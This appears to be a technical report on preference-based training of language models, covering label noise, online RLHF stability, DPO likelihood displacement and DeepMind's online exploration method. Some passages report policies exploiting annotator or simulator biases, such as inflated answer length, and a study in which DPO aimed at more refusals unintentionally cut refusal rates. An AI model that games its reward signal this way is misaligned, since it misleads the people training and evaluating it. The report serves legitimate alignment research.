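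The theory assumes that the learner handles noise well, but ordinary networks often don't. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) compared collecting repeat labels for old examples with labelling new ones, using images of handwritten digits with controlled errors added to the labels. As the noise increased, repeat labels became increasingly valuable by comparison, because too many wrong labels damaged the classifier.

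The best choice also depends on the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compares weak labels from a small language model, priced at $0.10, with good labels priced at $1. It was best to buy only weak labels with up to $64 to spend, and only good ones above $1,024. The analogy is imperfect, since a small model's errors are partly systematic and voting wouldn't remove them, but the result suggests that accuracy becomes more valuable once the trainer has enough examples. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) finds a similar dependence when ranking outputs. A scheme that chooses pairs by expected information gain works best when labels are limited, while a method that counts wins over many comparisons beats random pairing when labels are nearly unlimited.

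None of these experiments trains a policy on preference pairs, but the design in *Clean or Annotate* (2021) would be easy to adapt. It compares spending 12,000 annotations on 12,000 examples labelled once with spending them on 4,000 examples labelled three times, with a majority vote. For preferences, the test should include close pairs and real annotators, because a simulated judge that flips labels at a uniform rate would leave out the errors that make it hard to choose between new and repeated labels.

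## What keeps training stable when labels arrive as the policy changes?

Most methods for choosing comparisons assume that the policy keeps learning while labels come in. In offline training, people compare a fixed set of outputs, often from the reference policy, and the trainer fits the policy to the finished dataset. In online training, people compare outputs from the current policy, and the trainer updates the policy before collecting the next batch. Online labels are more useful because they concern what the policy now produces. They also make training less predictable, since each noisy update changes which outputs people compare next.

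### The feedback loop

In the wine-stain example, comparisons between salt water and the cleaner are useful until the policy has learned to recommend salt water. After that, it still has to learn details, such as whether to warn against hot water, and labels on the old pairs can't teach it those. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) adds that offline labels can't correct a policy that moves to outputs nobody has compared. An online trainer samples such an output as soon as it becomes common, and people then judge it.

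But the loop can also make a mistake harder to correct, because only pairs that contain both answers can get a label in favour of A. The starting policy produces both answers in 48% of sampled pairs. If a run of wrong labels lowers A's probability to 0.05, only 9.5% of pairs contain both, so corrections arrive a fifth as often. At a probability of 0.01, the share is 2%.

The next batch partly corrects the effect of randomly flipped labels, because its labels are independent, but errors that annotators share build up. If annotators mistake length for thoroughness, the policy learns to write longer answers. Annotators then compare long answers with even longer ones, and their labels push the length up again.

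A reward model adds another loop, because the policy's outputs become its next training data. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, note that an ordinary policy gradient treats the reward model as fixed. The full gradient has a second term, for how today's outputs will change the reward model when it retrains. In a simplified setting where the reward model learns from scores, the term roughly amounts to adding

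−γ (r − U) ‖∇r‖²

to each output's reward. Here r is the reward model's score, U is the output's true value, ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the correction. If an answer scores 8 but is worth 5, retraining on it will lower the score, so the correction lowers it in advance. An underrated answer gets a bonus.

In small simulations, ordinary training approached the best output and then drifted away, while the corrected version reached it. The drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true values, and a larger reward model substantially improved ordinary training.

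The language-model evidence is weaker. A Llama policy with 1 billion parameters generated eight candidates per prompt and trained on the highest-scoring one. The corrected version beat ordinary training in 63% of comparisons, ignoring ties. However, it scored the candidates using the labelling model's true preferences, which ordinary training didn't have. A practical version estimates the reward model's error from how its scores changed between two checkpoints. It won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374. Another training run might not reproduce this lead.

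### Why pushing down is less stable than pushing up

Both online and offline methods raise the probability of some outputs and lower that of others, and these two kinds of update behave differently. Suppose a policy π chooses among a few answers, each with its own logit, the number that the softmax function turns into a probability. An upward update of size s on answer y raises its logit by s(1 − π(y)) and lowers the logit of every other answer z by sπ(z). The update therefore shrinks toward zero as π(y) approaches 1.

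A downward push reverses the signs. The logit of y falls by s(1 − π(y)), which approaches s as π(y) approaches zero, so the push doesn't weaken as y becomes less likely. The logits of the other answers rise in proportion to their probabilities, so the most likely of those answers gains the most. The table shows one downward push with s = 1 on a policy with three answers.

| Answer | Before | After pushing C down | After pushing A down |
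|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

When training pushes down the unlikely answer C, B loses even more probability than C does, although nobody has judged B. All of the lost probability goes to A. Pushing down A instead spreads its probability over B and C.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call the first case the squeezing effect. It helps explain why a policy often learns better from its own samples. A rejected answer from another model is often very unlikely under the policy, whereas one the policy sampled itself is usually fairly likely. Online training doesn't remove the effect, though. *SPS* (2026) describes the same concentration under GRPO, which trains on the policy's own samples.

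*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the asymmetry in terms of the residual, the gap between the model's probabilities and the label. In a simplified model with fixed features, an upward step multiplies each component of the residual by about 1 − k and a downward step multiplies it by about 1 + k, where k is larger in directions where the loss curves more. If k stayed at 0.1, twenty upward steps would shrink a component to 12% of its size, and twenty downward steps would multiply it by 6.7. The growth has to stop eventually because no probability can exceed 1, but by then one output may have most of the probability.

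*Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) tested learning from accepted outputs and learning from rejected outputs separately. Its method, PMPO, raises the log-probability of accepted outputs, lowers that of rejected ones and subtracts a penalty, β KL(π_ref ‖ π). The reference policy comes first in this KL term, unlike in the usual penalty, so the penalty becomes very large if the policy gives almost no probability to outputs that the reference policy often produces. On simulated robots, learning from accepted actions alone worked about equally well at every β from 0 to 2. Learning from rejected actions alone needed a β above 1 and could quickly collapse without the penalty. Experiments with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model showed the same difference.

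Downward pushes can improve a policy a great deal, so trainers can't just drop them. In a robot-stacking task, copying 140,000 recorded episodes of mixed quality gave a reward of 24. Adding upward pushes on good actions raised it to 26, adding downward pushes on bad actions instead raised it to 77, and adding both raised it to 93. Abdolmaleki and colleagues built this dataset with few good examples among the labelled episodes to make the effect strong.

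### When both outputs lose probability

DPO's loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall while the preferred output becomes less likely, as long as the rejected output's log-probability falls further. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured a large case after training a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's data. The log-probability of the rejected responses fell by 26.35 and that of the preferred ones by 11.90, so the gap grew by 14.45 even though the preferred responses became about 150,000 times less likely. The log-probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85 over the same training.

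The lost probability can go to harmless paraphrases or to something much worse. Razin and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on a single prompt per run, with "No" as the preferred answer and "Never" as the rejected one. Averaged over ten runs with different prompts, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained. "No" and "Never" have similar representations inside the model, so the push to raise one and the push to lower the other largely cancel. The remaining push is along whatever distinguishes the two words, and this can raise the probability of an answer with the opposite meaning.

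"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" tried, in its main experiment, to make models refuse unsafe requests more often. The starting model wrote two responses to each request, and the label favoured a refusal over compliance. For more than 70% of requests, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Since the starting model wrote both responses, sampling from the policy doesn't prevent likelihood displacement (a fall in the preferred response's probability during training) when the two responses are too alike.

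Razin and colleagues measure this likeness by summing the model's internal representations over each response. They take the inner product of the two sums and subtract the squared norm of the preferred response's sum. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for response length, raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Discarding at least 85% of the pairs is a drawback when labels are scarce. Adding a term that directly raises the preferred response's probability also prevented the drop, but increased refusals less.

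Mouiche and Bahi keep every pair and weaken the downward push only where the rejected response is already unlikely. They multiply its log-probability ratio by

g = σ( 50(s − 0.10) ),

where s is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. At s = 0.20, g is 0.99 and training is almost ordinary DPO. At s = 0.02, g is 0.02 and the downward push nearly disappears. In the Pythia experiment, the preferred responses' log-probability then rose by 1.17 instead of falling by 11.90. The gap between preferred and rejected responses grew by only 8.48, so the model gave up some separation between them to keep the preferred responses likely.

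### Google DeepMind's online method

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, March 2026) combines online labels with measures to prevent collapse. The policy, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, trains on up to 200,000 different prompts in batches of 64, with one label per prompt. After each batch, the trainer updates a reward model on the new labels and then updates the policy.

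Let p be the reward model's estimate of the probability that output y beats output y′. For each pair, the policy moves in the direction

(p − ½) ∇ log π(y | x) − β ∇ KL(π_avg ‖ π),

where the penalty adds up the KL divergences at each token of y. The policy π_avg has parameters equal to a moving average of the trained policy's past parameters:

θ_avg ← ηθ_avg + (1 − η)θ.

If η is 0.99, for example, the average reflects roughly the last hundred updates. The penalty therefore resists sudden changes but does little to limit gradual drift, because the anchor moves with the policy.

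The trainer uses each pair in both orders. If the reward model estimates that y beats y′ with probability p = 0.7, the signal is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 for y and 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 for y′. A wrong label affects these signals only by changing the reward model, which has also learned from all the earlier labels.

According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier online algorithms of this kind "tank", meaning that performance improves for some number of batches and then collapses. Trainers can go back to a checkpoint from before the collapse, but that wastes the labels collected after it. They can also lower the learning rate, but that only delays the collapse and reduces how much the policy learns from each label. In the study's experiments, both remedies performed worse than preventing the collapse.

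The new remedy is an "affirmative nudge", a small positive constant c that the trainer adds to every signal. With c = 0.05, a value chosen here for illustration, the signals in the example become

0.7 − 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.25 for y, and 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.05 = −0.15 for y′.

The upward and downward signals cancel exactly without the nudge and sum to 2c, or 0.10, with it. For a near tie, both signals can become positive. At p = 0.52, they change from 0.02 and −0.02 to 0.07 and 0.03. If c reached 0.5, no signal would be negative, and training would reinforce, to some degree, everything the policy wrote.

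Such a small constant may matter because the outputs aren't fair samples from the policy. If they were, ∇ log π would average zero, and adding a constant to every signal would leave the average policy gradient unchanged. But the policy samples only from its five most likely tokens at each step, and many of the pairs consist of the best and worst of several answers. The constant therefore tends to keep probability on outputs that the policy already writes. It also weakens updates that lower an output's probability, and reverses them on near ties, where two similar outputs could cause displacement. This explanation is a conjecture, because Asghari and colleagues support the constant with training curves, not a derivation.

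### Choosing pairs with an ensemble

The last component is an ensemble of 100 small reward networks on top of the main reward model's shared layers. Each one sums the outputs of a trainable network and a fixed random one, so the ensemble's predictions differ most where the labels have provided little information. The ensemble increases the number of parameters by well under 5%.

For each prompt, the policy writes sixteen answers, which form 120 pairs, and the trainer uses the infomax rule to pick one pair for people to compare. One prompt asked whether a comment about water in food was positive or negative. The pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a label on it would have taught the reward model almost nothing. The pair with the most disagreement was "positive" and "Neutral".

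Infomax did much worse than double Thompson sampling in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments, where the language model stayed fixed. Infomax may work better in online training because the policy gradually stops producing bad answers, so fewer labels go to comparing bad answers with each other.

Asghari and colleagues compared four methods.

| Method | Source of the compared answers | Updates |
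|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | The starting policy | Reward model first, then policy |
| Periodic RLHF | A new policy every 400 batches | Both models start again from scratch each time |
| Online RLHF | The current policy | Both models learn after every batch |
| Information-directed exploration | The current policy, with the ensemble choosing pairs | Both models learn after every batch |

All three alternatives beat offline RLHF, and information-directed exploration improved the most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Periodic RLHF could not have had an advantage at that point, because it is identical to offline RLHF for the first 400 batches (25,600 labels).

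The reward model was essential. The best version without one improved somewhat on offline RLHF but was not competitive with online RLHF. One likely reason is the extra training signal the reward model provides from unlabelled pairs. For every 64 labels, online RLHF calculates signals for 512 ordered pairs, four for each labelled prompt and four for each of 64 further prompts.

### How far the result reaches

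The experiment simulated human annotators with a larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. This simulator scored both answers and sampled each choice from the Bradley–Terry model, the same choice model that the reward model being trained assumes. The experiment therefore tested stochastic preferences but not noise that violates this assumption, such as careless clicks, errors concentrated on difficult pairs or cyclic preferences.

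The same simulator calculated the win rates, so a policy that learns the simulator's biases will score well on the test. Asghari and colleagues chose a simulator much larger than the policy so that the simulator's choices would be complex. This makes the task harder but doesn't add human errors.

The tenfold saving is a measurement within this simulation, but the more striking 1,000-fold saving is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

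win rate = 1 − ½(n/a)^(−b)

to each method's results, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. The curves predict that a million labels with the new method would match a billion labels offline, which is 5,000 times the largest offline dataset they used. From the measured point of 20,000 labels against 200,000, this requires b to be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline RLHF. If the true ratio were 1.5, the saving at a million labels would be about 70-fold.

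### When repeated training settles, circles or concentrates

The DeepMind runs end after 200,000 prompts, so they can't show what happens if training continues indefinitely. In their February 2026 analysis, Chen and colleagues extend their formula for the optimal IPO policy to repeated rounds of training. In each round, the new policy is

π_new(y) ∝ π_t(y)^α π_ref(y)^(1−α) exp( P_t(y)/β ).

α sets how far the reference policy moves. At α = 0 the reference is always the original one, and at α = 1 it is the previous round's policy. P_t(y) is the average probability that y beats an answer from the current data source, which mixes the current policy (with weight λ) and a fixed distribution (with weight 1 − λ). The paper's β works in the opposite direction from the β in this report, so the formulas here use its inverse.

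The wine-stain pair shows the effect of α. Each round adds (p − ½)/β to the log-odds of answer A, while the part of the reference that stays fixed pulls them back. The log-odds settle at the original reference policy's value plus

(p − ½) / [ β(1 − α) ].

Training with a partly moving reference therefore ends at the same policy as training with a fixed reference and the smaller penalty β(1 − α). The table gives the final probability of answer A when β = 1.

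| Share of the reference that moves, α | Clean labels | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 1 | approaches 1 | approaches 1 |

With a fully moving reference, even a 51% preference eventually gives all the probability to one answer. Flipped labels slow this down but don't prevent it. Minority votes make each round's step smaller, but nothing preserves their influence over many rounds. The source of the comparisons makes no difference when there are only two answers, but when there are more, sampling from the current policy can widen the gaps between the best answers, so a higher λ also increases concentration.

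Preferences that run in a circle cause a different failure. Suppose each of three answers beats the next with probability ½ + a, and both the original reference policy and the fixed data source are uniform. Chen and colleagues prove that the balanced policy is unstable, and the policy keeps oscillating around it, when

α² + a²λ² / (3β²) > 1.

If each answer wins two-thirds of the time and all comparisons come from the current policy, training with a fixed reference oscillates only when β is below 0.10. With α = 0.9 the threshold rises to 0.22, and with α = 1 the policy oscillates at every β. For any preferences, training settles on a single policy if α and λ/β are small enough. DPO behaves in broadly the same way.

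Chen and colleagues also ran these equations on preferences constructed from human ratings in HelpSteer, with four answers per prompt. A larger α or λ/β increased oscillation in the 118 sets of answers whose preferences formed cycles, and increased concentration in the 4,924 sets with a consistent order. They trained no language models in these runs. They also picked a rating attribute at random for each pair, so helpfulness could decide one comparison and verbosity the next, and some of the cycles may therefore be artificial.

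The DeepMind method resembles the case where α is close to 1, because its anchor is a moving average and most of its answers come from the current policy. The theory suggests that such a method would eventually concentrate on a few answers. The reported win rates wouldn't show this, because each policy always chose its most likely next token in the tests.

### Trading speed for stability

Trainers can slow the policy down in several ways, and each one limits something different.

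| Measure | What it limits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient clipping | The length of one update | Correct labels in an unusual batch count for less |
| Fixed reference policy | The total distance from the start | The policy may stop short of better outputs |
| Moving reference policy | The speed of change | The policy can drift or concentrate over time |
| Larger batches | The random error in each update | The policy learns from older outputs |

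Gradient clipping shortens a batch's combined gradient if it exceeds a set length. If the limit is 2 and a few extreme pairs produce a gradient of length 10, clipping divides the whole gradient by five, including the contributions from ordinary pairs. The direction stays the same, so a batch dominated by wrong labels still moves the policy the wrong way, though not as far. Clipping doesn't help against a small error that recurs in every batch without pushing the gradient over the limit. The DeepMind method and its baselines all clip their gradients, so the study doesn't show how much clipping contributes.

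A fixed reference policy gives more lasting protection, but how strongly to penalise departures from it depends on how good that policy is. In Calandriello and colleagues' experiments on summarising articles, online IPO needed more training steps to reach its best performance as the penalty grew. Abdolmaleki and colleagues replaced the reference policy every few steps in most of their tests so that the trained policy could keep improving.

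A compromise, which Calandriello and colleagues call IPO-MD, is to keep the fixed reference but sample the compared outputs from a mixture of the current and reference policies. Their 770-million-parameter policy trained with IPO-MD won 48.5% of comparisons against online IPO, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points across seeds. The mixture made no clear difference to quality in that test, so its value depends on whether the preferences would make training unstable without it.

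Batch size is the setting most directly tied to label noise. Suppose every label in a batch concerns a pair like the wine-stain one, and 20% of labels are flipped, so each label favours the better answer 64% of the time. If the margins are still near zero, the majority decides the direction of the update. The majority is wrong about 8% of the time with 16 labels and less than 1% of the time with 64. On close pairs, a batch with 20% flips needs about 178 labels to match the signal-to-noise ratio of a clean batch of 64.

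Larger batches also leave fewer rounds in which to adjust the policy. With 20,000 labels, batches of 64 allow about 312 rounds of fresh outputs, while batches of 1,024 allow about 20. Halving the learning rate has a similar averaging effect and keeps the outputs fresh, but the policy needs about twice as many labels to move the same distance.

Small batches are harder to organise with human annotators than with a simulator. A team producing 2,500 labels a week, roughly the rate Liu and colleagues reported, would finish about 39 batches of 64 labels each week. The trainer has to update the models and generate new answers between batches, so annotators must either wait or start on answers from a slightly older policy.
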